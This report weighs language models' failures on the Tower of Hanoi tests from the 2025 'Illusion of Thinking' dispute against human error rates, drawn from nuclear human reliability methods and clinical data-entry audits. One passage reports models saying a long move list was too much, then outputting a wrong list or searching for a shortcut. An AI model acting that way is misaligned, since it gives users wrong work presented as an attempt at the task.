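# Human error rates on long rote procedures as a baseline for machine execution

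## What counts as a step, an error and a human baseline?

A rote procedure is a task whose steps are all laid out in advance, such as adding a column of figures, copying serial numbers into a ledger or working down a checklist before take-off. People get some of this work wrong even when they know exactly what to do. Safety engineers have tried to estimate how often, and psychologists have studied why. The same kind of work is now also given to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text one fragment at a time. When a model has the full instructions and still makes mistakes, whether that shows it cannot reason depends partly on how often a person would make mistakes on the same task. The people who argued about this most loudly, in June 2025, had no figure for that rate.

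### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested this puzzle and three others on reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. A simulator checked the list of moves, and a single illegal move failed the whole attempt. The models usually solved small towers but almost always failed on larger ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to perfect at five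 discs, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% at eight and collapsed at nine.

In the variant that caused the stir, the Apple team added the solution to the prompt as pseudocode: move all but the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the rest on top of it, applying the same rule to each smaller stack. They also reminded the models to track which disc was on top of each peg. The models still failed at about the same number of discs. The team had expected an improvement, because finding a solution ought to take more computation than following one.

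Lawrence Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, and Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that the models gained nothing from being shown the algorithm because it is all over the internet and they already knew it. If so, the models were executing a known procedure in both versions of the test, which makes the comparison with people more pressing.

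Other objections went to the measurement. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the longest answers would not fit into the models' output. That comment needs careful handling, since Claude did most of the writing and Lawsen, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, later described it as a joke full of errors. But anyone can redo the arithmetic. At about ten tokens a move, eight discs need some 2,550 tokens and twelve discs about 41,000, both within the limit, while thirteen discs need about 82,000. So the limit explains failures on very tall towers, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped every size above twelve from their revised version. It does nothing to explain eight. (Lawsen was also right that some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution at all. The revision leaves those out too.)

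A better objection is that the scoring counted answers as failed attempts even when the model had not attempted the procedure. When Chan reran the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output for nine or more discs contained a remark that the task needed too many tokens, the correct algorithm, and then a wrong list of moves with no working. Goedecke saw something similar from DeepSeek-R1 at ten discs, where the working included a claim that listing 1,023 moves by hand was impossible, followed by a search for a shortcut.

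The case for real execution errors is stronger at eight discs. Shojaee and colleagues found the first illegal move at around move 40 to 50 of 255, long before output length could matter. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-limit explanation directly by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each batch starting where the last one ended. The model still failed from about eight discs. The test covered one model with ten attempts per size, so the exact threshold means little, but output length cannot explain all the failures.

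Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the Apple result devastating, but conceded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that many people "screw up on versions of the Tower of Hanoi with 8 discs". His answer was "that's why we invented computers", and he argued that a machine should be as reliable as other machines. When people fail, he wrote, it is often for lack of memory, which does not excuse a system with gigabytes of it. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he compared language models with calculators, which do not make arithmetical errors. Chan saw human limits as a reason for leniency. He wrote that he almost certainly could not write out 1,023 moves without an error and would write a script instead. Goedecke asked how many people could work through a thousand moves, and thought that those who could not would lack patience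 rather than reasoning.

All of this is intuition. Marcus took his concession from an anonymous account on X, and none of the three cited a measurement. A PubMed search turned up no study of people on eight or more discs. The studies it did turn up stop at three, four or five:

- *Influence of allelic variations in relation to norepinephrine and mineralocorticoid receptors*, a pilot study of psychopathic traits, used five discs (31 moves) with a five-minute limit.
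- *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase* had 26 undergraduates practise with four discs (15 moves).
- *Prospective memory and executive functions in adults across the wider autistic spectrum* started people on three and gave four to those who succeeded.

Psychologists use the puzzle to test planning, so they give participants the rules and the goal, let them find the moves, and record the time and the number of moves. Even with a taller tower, these studies would not provide a baseline for rote execution, because they don't give participants the solution and count how often they depart from it.

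### Steps and errors

A *step* is the smallest action in a procedure that someone can mark right or wrong, such as typing one digit of a phone number. In Tower of Hanoi the obvious step is one move, but a step could also be one token of a model's output, and the choice changes the error rate. If each move takes ten tokens, one wrong token in 10,000 amounts to roughly one wrong move in 1,000.

The number of steps also depends on how the procedure is written. In Checker Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles, the solver swaps red and blue checkers along a line, and with four of each colour the answer takes only 24 moves. Shojaee and colleagues supplied an algorithm for this puzzle too, and again saw no real improvement. But that algorithm is a search, in which the solver tries a legal move, carries on, and backs up when stuck. Following it exactly takes far more than 24 steps, and Chan points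 out that the work of guessing and checking grows exponentially with the number of checkers. The Hanoi pseudocode produces exactly one move each time it runs, which makes it a much cleaner example of a rote procedure.

The *per-step error rate* is the number of errors divided by the number of steps at which an error could have happened. A clerk who copies 2,000 meter readings and gets four wrong has a rate of 0.002. Safety engineers call the rate for a person under stated conditions the human error probability. A Tower of Hanoi attempt that fails with an illegal move at move 50 counts as 50 steps, not the full 255, because there is no valid position to continue from. *Whole-run success* is the share of attempts that reach the end with no uncorrected error. A clerk who fills in 40 forms and gets every box right on 38 of them has a whole-run success of 95%. The Apple accuracy figures measure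 whole-run success, so a model that gets 98 of every 100 moves right can still score nearly zero.

Errors also differ in kind. A *slip* is an action that goes wrong although the intention was right, as when someone means to press 6 but presses 9. A *lapse* is a failure of memory, such as putting the kettle on and forgetting to add the tea. A *mistake* is an action that goes as intended but follows a wrong plan or rule, as when a traveller correctly reads last year's timetable and misses the train. These three terms describe what happened in the person's mind. An observer can see either an *omission*, a step left out (no salt in the soup), or a *commission*, a step done wrongly (sugar instead of salt).

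People can misread the plan for a rote procedure, although having the plan supplied should leave little room for mistakes. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the smallest disc goes first to the target peg if the number of discs is odd and to the spare peg if it is even. A solver who believes it always goes first to the target peg can work through eight discs without a slip, make 255 legal moves, and finish with a perfect tower on the wrong peg. Every move differs from the correct list, so an examiner could count 255 errors or one, though one is the sensible count for most purposes.

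The Apple simulator would have flagged nothing until the end of that run, because it checked whether each move was legal and whether the final position was right, not whether the moves followed the supplied algorithm. Execution therefore went wrong no later than the first illegal move, at moves 40 to 50, and may have gone wrong earlier.

### From one step to a whole run

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability p. Then it goes right with probability 1 − p. If the steps do not affect one another, two steps in a row both go right with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and a run of N steps comes out clean with probability

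(1 − p)^N.

If p = 0.001, or one error in a thousand steps, the formula gives about a 77% chance of an error-free run over the 255 moves of eight discs, and about 36% over the 1,023 moves of ten discs. The chance is 50% when (1 − p)^N = 0.5. For small p, N is then about 0.69/p, or about 690 steps here, which is more than nine discs require but fewer than ten.

| Discs | Moves | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
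|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves and therefore roughly squares the chance of a clean run. A solver with a constant error rate of one in a hundred moves would have a 73% chance of a clean run at five discs and an 8% chance at eight. This looks much like a collapse when plotted by number of discs, even though the solver's error rate hasn't changed. A steep drop on such a chart is weak evidence of a breakdown in reasoning unless someone has compared it with the drop a constant error rate would produce.

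The formula rests on three assumptions, and real work violates all of them to some degree.

A single per-step error rate assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong. But in the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi solution, 127 of the 255 moves are forced, because only one legal move leaves the smallest disc where it is. A solver who has noticed this should rarely get those moves wrong. The error rate may also change as the task gets longer. Marcus put Claude's score at seven discs at under 80%. If the error rate held steady, that would imply a score of up to 64% at eight discs, but Claude hardly ever succeeded there.

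The formula (1 − p)^n for the chance of completing n steps without error treats errors as independent. But people get tired or lose their place, and one error then leads to others. This clustering can raise the share of error-free runs even when the average error rate stays the same. A hundred runs of 255 moves at p = 0.001 contain about 26 errors. About 77 runs are error-free if those errors are scattered at random, but 90 are if all 26 fall in ten runs.

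It also leaves out *recovery*, which means noticing an error and correcting it before it does harm. If a solver catches nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls from p = 0.001 to 0.0001, and the chance of solving ten discs rises from 36% to 90%. Catching nine errors in ten therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many, though how many errors people and models actually catch is an empirical question.

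### Which human?

"How well would a person do?" has at least three answers, even for one fixed procedure.

The person might work unaided, as Goedecke had in mind when he wanted the smug commenters given pen and paper. Even then, conditions matter a good deal. One reader replying to Chan objected to the talk of children solving the puzzle, because a child with the wooden toy can see where every disc is, unlike a child who has to write an error-free list of moves from a verbal description. The models Apple tested were in the second child's position, with no board and only their own earlier text to refer to.

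The person might instead have tools. Chan's script would print all 1,023 moves in under a second, and the only possible errors would be in the script. Language models can write that script too, but Shojaee and colleagues deliberately ruled it out because they wanted to see the models work through the steps.

The baseline could also be a team in which one person carries out the steps and another checks them. Organisations often arrange work this way when errors have serious consequences. With the illustrative numbers above, a checker who catches nine in ten errors would raise the success rate on eight discs from 77% to 97%.

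Much of the 2025 dispute came from mixing up different comparisons. Marcus compared a model without tools to a computer, while Chan compared the same model to himself without tools, so they could agree on every result and still disagree about what it meant. The right comparison depends on what the model would replace. For example, a hospital that already has two nurses check every drug chart learns little from the error rate of one nurse working alone.

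## How do safety engineers estimate the chance that a person gets a step wrong?

The formula (1 − p)^N is only as accurate as the estimate of p. Engineers have needed estimates of p for people since the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratories in the US began studying human error, first in aircraft weapons systems and later in the making and handling of nuclear weapons. In *human reliability analysis*, engineers estimate human error probabilities (HEPs) for use in risk assessments, which would otherwise cover only equipment. If a cooling system can fail because a pump breaks or because an operator forgets to reopen a valve, the assessment needs a probability for each.

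The founding method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Swain and Guttmann set it out in a 1980 draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The final version, from 1983, is also meant to help readers recognise equipment, written procedures and plant practices that make errors more likely.

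### Splitting the task into steps

In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) have the analyst first question an operator about each point of the task until the analyst could do it, or at least follow someone else doing it. The analyst then breaks the task into small units of action and lists the likely errors of omission and commission in each one.

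Safety engineers count errors more narrowly than a simulator counts illegal moves. Bell and Swain treat an action as an error only if it could make some desired state of the plant less likely, so harmless slips don't count. They also seldom consider actions the procedure didn't call for. An analyst might allow for an operator choosing the wrong switch, but won't usually predict which wrong switch.

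Splitting a task into its parts matters because the published probabilities apply to single items. Kelly and Boring (2009) warn in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, that people often misapply THERP by picking one probability for a whole task without modelling its parts.

### Looking up a nominal value

For each possible error the analyst finds the closest match in THERP's tables and reads off a *nominal HEP*, the probability under ordinary conditions. These are the standard values for leaving out an item of a written procedure and for choosing the wrong control on a panel:

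| Error | Condition | Nominal HEP | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting an item | Check-off column, 10 items or fewer | 0.001 | 3 |
| Omitting an item | Check-off column, more than 10 items | 0.003 | 3 |
| Omitting an item | No check-off column, 10 items or fewer | 0.003 | 3 |
| Omitting an item | No check-off column, more than 10 items | 0.01 | 3 |
| Omitting an item | Procedure available but not used | 0.05 | 5 |
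| Choosing the wrong control | Similar controls, told apart only by labels | 0.003 | 3 |
| Choosing the wrong control | Controls in clearly marked functional groups | 0.001 | 3 |
| Choosing the wrong control | Controls set into a diagram of the system | 0.0005 | 10 |

A check-off column is a space beside each item where the operator marks it as done. Analysts assign a lower error rate for the column only if the operator uses it properly. If someone does eight items and then ticks all eight, analysts use the error rates for a procedure without a column.

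"Ordinary conditions" here means the conditions Bell and Swain assume: a plant in normal operation, no emergency, no protective clothing, average management controls, a control room with adequate light and tolerable noise, and qualified staff with at least six months in the job. The values therefore describe someone closer to a practised clerk than to a volunteer seeing a task for the first time.

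The *error factor* expresses how far the true probability might be from the nominal one. Dividing the nominal value by the error factor gives a low estimate (the 5th percentile), and multiplying by it gives a high one (the 95th). For example, an HEP of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 has a range of 0.0002 to 0.005.

The nominal value is the median of this range. The distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve, so the mean is higher than the median. The mean equals the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor)/1.645. This is about 1.25 times the median for an error factor of 3 and 2.7 times for an error factor of 10. For a nominal value of 0.003 with an error factor of 3, a risk assessment that needs the average rate should use about 0.0037 instead.

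The bounds of the range rest on judgement and represent the spread of probabilities that an analyst might expect across all the circumstances in which people perform the action, including differences in skill and physical surroundings. Bell and Swain make clear that the range is not a statistical confidence interval.

### Adjusting for conditions

Next the analyst adjusts the nominal value for *performance shaping factors*, the conditions that raise or lower the chance of error. THERP mainly adjusts for stress, type of task and experience, using multipliers of 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10. Moderately high stress doubles the HEP for an experienced person doing step-by-step work. The analyst uses judgement for other conditions. If a plant's labels are much worse than the recognised standards, Bell and Swain would move the HEP towards the top of its range, and a particularly good system of warning tags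 might justify a lower value.

They concede that deciding whether a plant is "normal" for the industry is highly subjective, and that an analyst learns to do it only by seeing several plants. Two competent analysts can therefore start from the same table row and reach different estimates.

The analyst also adjusts for dependence, since a person who gets one step wrong may be more likely to get the next one wrong.

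### Building the event tree

The analyst then draws the steps as a tree that splits at each step into a left branch for success and a right branch for failure. Each path from top to bottom is one way the job could go. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding the probabilities of all the failing paths gives the probability that the job fails.

Kelly and Boring use an example in which a crew has to restore signal power, restore control power and close at least one of two valves. The crew fails to restore signal power with probability 0.01, and the same goes for control power. It misses the first valve with probability 0.01, but having missed that one, it misses the second with probability 0.5. The tree has three failing paths:

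- The crew does not restore signal power: 0.01.
- It restores signal power but not control power: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.
- It restores both but leaves both valves open: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0049.

The total is 0.0248, and adding 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005 gives nearly the same answer because the probabilities are small. Missing only one valve does no harm because closing the other is enough, unlike an illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi tests.

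### Adding recovery

Recovery may come from a checker, an alarm or an automatic safety system. On the tree, a dashed line leads from the failed branch back to the success path. In a longer version of the valve example, the crew must also start a pump. If the operator forgets, the supervisor may still do it, so this part of the job fails only when both miss it.

Bell and Swain often leave recovery until the end to save work. If the chance of an uncorrected error is already too small to affect the plant's safety, nobody needs to estimate how often someone would have caught it. This is sensible for a safety case, but as a result some published estimates include recovery and others do not. Finally, the analyst may vary one value or assumption at a time to see which ones affect the result most.

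### A procedure with 20 steps

For example, an experienced operator might carry out a written 20-item procedure once, under normal conditions, with nobody checking. A list of more than ten items counts as long, so the chance of omitting each item is 0.003 with a check-off column and 0.01 without one. If omissions are independent, the chance of missing at least one item is 1 − 0.997^20 ≈ 6% with the column and 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18% without it.

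| Case | With check-off | Without check-off |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions only, nominal values | 94% | 82% |
| Omissions only, low end of the range | 98% | 94% |
| Omissions only, high end of the range | 83% | 54% |
| Omissions only, moderately high stress | 89% | 67% |
| Omissions and wrong controls, nominal values | 89% | 77% |

The fifth row assumes that every item involves picking one control from a set of similar ones told apart only by their labels, which adds 0.003 to the chance of error on each item. This row comes closer than those above it to estimating the chance that the whole run succeeds, but it still leaves out other errors, such as turning the right control the wrong way. An operator who had the procedure but worked from memory would complete all 20 items without skipping one about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

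In the low and high rows, the error rates for all 20 items move down or up together. That is reasonable if the uncertainty is about the plant or the operator, because a careless operator is careless at every step. It would exaggerate the spread if each item's error rate varied separately.

If a colleague caught nine omissions in ten, the nominal success rates for omissions would rise to 99.4% and 98%, and the check-off column would matter much less.

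### SPAR-H, HEART and IDHEAS-DATA

THERP takes a lot of work, and the field now has dozens of alternatives. Three of them show how much the inputs can differ.

The NRC uses SPAR-H (the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk human reliability method) as a quicker tool. The analyst classifies the job as a diagnosis, with a nominal HEP of 0.01, or an action, with a nominal HEP of 0.001. The analyst then multiplies that value by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty and work processes. An action with "available, but poor" written procedures gets a multiplier of 5, and one with no procedures gets 50. Having at least five times as much time as the job needs cuts the HEP by a factor of ten.

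Multiplying like this can go wrong. Suppose an operator has no procedure (50), only just enough time (10), extreme stress (5) and a moderately complex job (2). The product is 5,000, and 0.001 × 5,000 gives a "probability" of 5. When three or more conditions are bad, SPAR-H therefore uses

HEP = 0.001 × M / (0.001 × (M − 1) + 1),

where M is the product of the multipliers. Here that gives 0.83. The formula keeps the answer below 1, though nobody should read much into the second digit.

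HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1980s Britain. Analysts choose the closest match from a short list of generic tasks, then adjust its human error probability (HEP) for *error-producing conditions*, each with a maximum effect. Shortage of time, for example, can multiply the HEP by up to 11. The analyst judges what proportion of the maximum effect applies, and the multiplier is (maximum − 1) × proportion + 1. At 40%, shortage of time multiplies the HEP by 5. Researchers have since reviewed about 30 years of human factors literature to check the conditions and their multipliers.

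IDHEAS-DATA is a collection of evidence, not a calculation method. NRC staff built it from an extensive literature review to support the agency's newer family of methods, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System. It combines data from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments with expert judgement. It has no single nominal value for a routine action. IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC method that relies on this evidence, starts with an error probability of 0.0001 for simple execution and raises it as conditions get worse.

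| Method | What the number covers | Value for routine action |
|---|---|---|
| THERP | Omitting one item of a procedure | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SPAR-H | One action, which may have many steps | 0.001 |
| HEART | Highly practised routine task, under the best conditions | 0.0004 |
| HEART | Changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| HEART | Routine, rapid task needing little skill | 0.02 |
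| IDHEAS-ECA | Simple execution, before adjustment | 0.0001 |

Whether an error rate applies to a whole task or a single step matters more than the differences between the methods' numbers. Kelly and Boring list setting up a line of valves as an example of a SPAR-H action, and note that SPAR-H does not require the analyst to split the task. For a line-up of 20 items, SPAR-H's nominal chance of failure for the whole job is 0.1%, and HEART's value for following procedures with some checking is 0.3%. THERP's nominal omission rate with a check-off column, applied to each item, gives about 6% before recovery. Recovery could close much of that gap, since staff will notice many missed valves, but a difference of twentyfold or more shows why a human error rate should be quoted with its unit. Treating SPAR-H's 0.001 as the per-step rate for a person copying digits, and comparing it with a language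 model's rate per token, would be a serious error.

SPAR-H's designers derived its human error probabilities from THERP, so agreement between the two methods is no evidence that either is right.

### Where the numbers come from

THERP's data came from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, with expert estimates added. Swain and Guttmann also discuss dynamic simulators, military data, field studies and laboratory experiments on artificial tasks. Bell and Swain write that most of the human error probabilities are extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear plants that require similar behaviour, and tell analysts to use better data when they can find it.

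The extrapolation is partly an advantage for this report, because the figure might carry over to other written procedures if the chance of skipping an item depends mainly on the list, the tick boxes and the person. But it is only a hypothesis that people would behave similarly on those procedures, and THERP's distinction between lists of up to ten items and longer lists does not support using the same value for a list of 1,000.

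Safety engineers can also estimate error rates from reports of real incidents instead of relying on judgement. Voska and O'Brien (1984), in *Human Error Probability Estimation Using Licensee Event Reports*, worked with the reports that US plants file with the regulator. A report that an operator left a valve shut doesn't show how many times operators opened it correctly, so the reports alone don't give an error rate. They also miss errors that someone caught early or that had no consequences. In 2013, Preischl and Hellmich derived probabilities for several dozen tasks from event reports at German nuclear plants by also estimating how often staff had performed each task. These probabilities still exclude any errors that were never reported.

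In a simulator, an observer sees every attempt at a step, so analysts can divide errors by attempts to get an error rate. But simulators are expensive, and the crews know that someone is watching. More recently, the NRC has collected data from crews' regular simulator training, and Korean researchers have built a similar collection. Training sessions produce many more observations than special experiments, though they concentrate on emergencies.

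When analysts lack data, they ask experts for estimates. Kelly and Boring point out that people are poor at turning what they know into probabilities, that experts often disagree, and that one person can dominate a group. On one NRC worksheet, each expert gives a typical case and a worst case, which are treated as the median and the 95th percentile, so the resulting range rests on two guesses. In their course, Kelly and Boring therefore warn against substituting an expert's estimate for measured data.

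### Do the predictions hold up?

*The validation of three Human Reliability Quantification techniques* (Kirwan, Kennedy and colleagues, 1997) is the best-known direct test of THERP and HEART. It also covers JHEDI, a quick method from the British nuclear fuel industry. Thirty British assessors, ten for each method, estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose real error rates the researchers already knew.

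Most assessors' estimates rose and fell with the true values. Roughly seven in ten estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and fewer than four in ten were within a factor of three. No method performed clearly better than the others.

That second figure suggests that an error factor of 3 is too narrow. Taken at face value, an error factor of 3 implies that about nine in ten true values should fall within a factor of three of the nominal one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the result pools three methods, THERP gives some tasks larger error factors, and the assessors also had to choose the right row and adjustments. But THERP users have to make those choices too. The printed range covers uncertainty about the number in the table but leaves out much of the uncertainty about whether that number is the right one for the job.

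The International HRA Empirical Study compared predictions with the behaviour of 14 crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway. Teams of analysts estimated how likely crews were to fail at particular actions during a steam generator leak or a loss of cooling water. Their estimates for the same action could differ by a factor of ten or more. In a follow-up study in the United States, several teams applied the same method and still disagreed.

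These studies are weaker evidence about rote execution than they might appear, because the crews had to recognise what was happening and respond within a time limit, which is much harder than working down a list. Fourteen crews are also far too few to test a small probability. If none of the 14 fails at an action, the true HEP could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence). Showing that an HEP is no higher than 0.003 with the same confidence would take about 1,000 attempts without an error, and seeing ten errors at that rate would take around 3,300 attempts.

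Another objection is that adding up nominal omission rates may be a poor way to predict accidents. The NRC's ATHEANA method is based on the view that serious failures by well-trained staff with detailed procedures usually happen because the situation is unfamiliar or the training and procedure don't fit it, not because someone randomly misses a step. This objection is weaker for rote work, where the procedure fits by definition and a missed step is an error whether or not an accident follows.

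### How far can a value such as 0.003 be trusted?

A value of 0.003 is good evidence that a trained person using a check-off list misses roughly one item in several hundred. The true rate is probably between 0.001 and 0.01, but the estimate isn't precise enough to distinguish 0.002 from 0.005. Kelly and Boring give error rates of 0.001 to 0.01 for ordinary performance and 0.00001 to 0.0001 for exceptionally good performance, and say that regulators are tempted to push estimates lower than is realistic.

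THERP's comparisons are probably more reliable than its individual values. Even if every number in the table is off by a factor of two, it is still plausible that a check-off column helps and that a long list is worse than a short one. Swain and Guttmann made similarly limited claims for the draft, presenting its probabilities as adequate for comparing the merits of equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants".

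The width of the range matters more as procedures get longer. For 20 items, an error rate of 0.001 per item gives a 98% chance of finishing without error, and a rate of 0.009 gives 83%. For the 255 moves of an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, the same rates give 77% and 10%, and the nominal 0.003 gives 46%. An analyst could honestly use THERP to argue that a person would usually finish such a procedure without error, or hardly ever.

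Given Kirwan's results, a factor of ten either way is a sensible margin when comparing a language model with the handbook's rate of 0.003. A model that skips one step in ten is clearly worse than that rate, and one that skips one in 100,000 is clearly better. If a model's rate is between about 0.0003 and 0.03, the handbook's estimate is too imprecise to show which is better, and the comparison needs error counts from people doing comparable work.

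## How often do people err in clerical work and arithmetic?

The best records of people doing comparable work come from clinical trials. Trial staff copy thousands of values from forms and hospital records into a database. Auditors later check a sample of the entries against the originals, which directly measures the error rate per step.

### Copying forms into a database

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, collected 93 papers, published from 1978 to 2008, that gave enough detail to divide errors by fields inspected. A field is one blank on a form, such as a date of birth or a blood pressure reading. The rates ran from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields, or from 0.02% to 28%. The team excluded nine outliers and pooled the rest by method:

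- Record abstraction, in which someone reads a patient's medical record and picks out the values the trial needs: 6.57%.
- Optical scanning, in which software reads the forms: 0.74%.
- Single entry, in which one person types in the form: 0.29%.
- Double entry, in which two people type it independently and a third settles any differences: 0.14%.

The single-entry error rate of 0.29% per field is almost exactly THERP's nominal 0.003 for skipping an item on a long check-off list. The match is probably luck, since a field is not a checklist item and the individual single-entry studies range from 4 to 650 errors per 10,000. Still, the error rate for ordinary form typing is close to what safety engineers would have guessed. At that rate, a person would get through 255 fields without an error about 48% of the time.

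Garza and colleagues warn that differences in how auditors count errors can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. Even in their own work, counting was hard to keep consistent. One reviewer took the numbers from the papers, then repeated the job on a tenth of them at least a year later, and the two sets of error counts agreed only 85% of the time.

The error rate for data entry depends on whether errors are counted per box, per question or per questionnaire. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared three ways of entering 398 questionnaires from Danish hip patients. Single entry produced eight errors in the tick-box answers and double entry produced one. The paper counted every box as a field, including boxes that patients left empty, so the error rate for single entry was 0.04% (eight errors in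 21,608 fields). The same eight errors come to 0.17% of the 4,776 questions and 2% of the questionnaires. A typist presumably enters one code per question, so 0.17% is the closest of the three to a per-step rate.

That rate could be slightly too low, because the team accepted an answer as correct whenever single entry, double entry and the scanner all agreed, and so would have missed any tick that all three misread in the same way. Each patient also wrote down one number from 0 to 100, and single entry got two of those 99 numbers wrong. Handwriting may be harder to read than a tick, but two errors are too few to estimate how much harder.

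### Scattered errors and clustered errors

The formula (1 − p)^N assumes that errors occur independently, and typing errors sometimes do. According to *A Method for Analyzing Typewriting and Typesetting Errors* (1961), errors in typed reports and printers' proofs very often follow a Poisson distribution, which results when rare events happen independently at a steady rate. Average rates were as high as 10 errors per 6,000 keystrokes, or about 0.17%. The usual errors were missing, extra, wrong and transposed letters.

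*Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* covers four research sites where staff entered every value twice, with more than a million values per site. Before corrections, the two entries disagreed on 0.015% of values at Gambissara, 0.027% at Madina Fall, 1.54% at Dangassa and 2.12% at Dioro. The highest rate was about 140 times the lowest, although all four sites used the same system.

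The errors at the two bad sites were also heavily clustered. At Dangassa, 56% of the records had no disagreements, and the other 659 averaged 35 each. Each person's record held about 1,000 values, so the error rate of 1.54% comes to about 15 disagreements per record, and if they had been independent, almost every record would have had at least one. At Gambissara, the records with any disagreement averaged fewer than two.

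Clusters of 35 suggest that something went wrong for whole stretches of a form. For example, two typists might have read a code differently, or one might have skipped a page. Either would sensibly count as one error, but it shows up as dozens. The rate of 1.54% per value therefore makes clean Dangassa records seem much rarer than they were, and it is a poor guide to how often a typist hit the wrong key.

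### Why reading a record is worse than copying a form

In the pooled figures, record abstraction has about 23 times the error rate of single entry. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* (Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham, 2008) had reported a bigger gap in the published averages. Audits that compared a database with the trial's own forms found an average of 14 errors per 10,000 fields, while audits that compared it with the original source, usually the medical record, found 976.

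The second kind of audit catches errors from every stage, including copying from record to form, while the first catches only typing errors. This difference can't explain most of the gap, because Nahm and colleagues found only 14.3 errors per 10,000 fields when they audited 24 addiction-treatment sites against the original source. Staff at these sites had first recorded the data on structured worksheets with a labelled space for each value, and the software flagged entries that were missing or out of range.

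The same data centre also audited an epilepsy trial in which staff took values straight from the medical records of patients with complicated conditions, sometimes during hospital stays. The audit found 139 errors in 3,250 fields, or 4.3%. The fields came from only five patients, so a couple of messy charts could have raised the rate considerably.

Copying a form only requires reading a value and typing it, but abstracting a record also requires finding the value, choosing between several candidates (a patient may have had four blood pressure readings that morning), deciding whether a doctor's phrase counts as a diagnosis, and translating it into the form's categories. Any of these steps can go wrong through a mistake as well as a slip. Nahm and colleagues point out that auditors have the same problem, because they must find the right passage in the record again to check an entry. Some of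 the 6.57% is therefore disagreement between the abstractor and the auditor.

Abstraction also makes it easy to leave data out. Goldberg, Niemierko and colleagues (2010) note in *Summary Page* that omitted data are more common than wrongly entered data in clinical research databases. They studied a cancer database in which the date of relapse could be blank even though other parts of the same patient's record showed a relapse. A typist cannot tell from a blank field alone that the information exists elsewhere.

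Error rates for abstraction can be much higher than 6.57%, or nearly as low as those for copying. One estimate cited by *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* put the error rate at about 30% for people extracting data from journal articles for systematic reviews, regardless of their experience, though it counted any small discrepancy from the reference as an error. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* describes a chart review with six errors in 1,100 values, or 0.5%. The reviewer knew the material and was copying lung-function results from structured text, with double entry as a safeguard. Five of the six errors were typing errors.

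Abstraction from an ordinary medical record isn't a rote procedure in the sense used here, because the abstractor's instructions don't include every step. The error rate for typing a form is the right baseline for a model that is copying values.

### Numbers in view and numbers in memory

People also do worse when they can't look back at what they are copying. In *A Taxonomy of Number Entry Error*, Wiseman, Cairns and Cox had 20 people, nearly all postgraduate students, type numbers into an iPad under two conditions designed to provoke errors.

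In the memory task, each person typed 30 numbers of two to five digits, always entering the previous number while remembering the current one. They got 226 of the 600 numbers wrong without noticing (38%). In the other task, the numbers had eight digits and stayed on the screen, but people also had to press a reset button when a repeating tone changed. They left 26 of 600 numbers wrong (4.3%). That comes to about 0.5% of the 4,932 characters they typed.

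The difference between the two conditions is more useful than the 38% figure, which shouldn't be taken as a rate for typing numbers. When people could see the number, they corrected 64 errors and missed 26. When they had to rely on memory, they corrected 35 and missed 226, because they had nothing to check a misremembered number against. Many of the errors involved shuffled, added or dropped digits, and Wiseman and colleagues concluded that the most common errors arose before people started typing.

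### Spreadsheets

Many of the human error rates in circulation come from lists of studies that Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has compiled over many years. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) summarises 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets for a variety of tasks. On average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong. A spreadsheet cell often depends on other cells, so the chance of a wrong result grows with the length of the chain. With 25 cells in a chain and an error rate of 3.9%, the final figure would be wrong 63% of the time.

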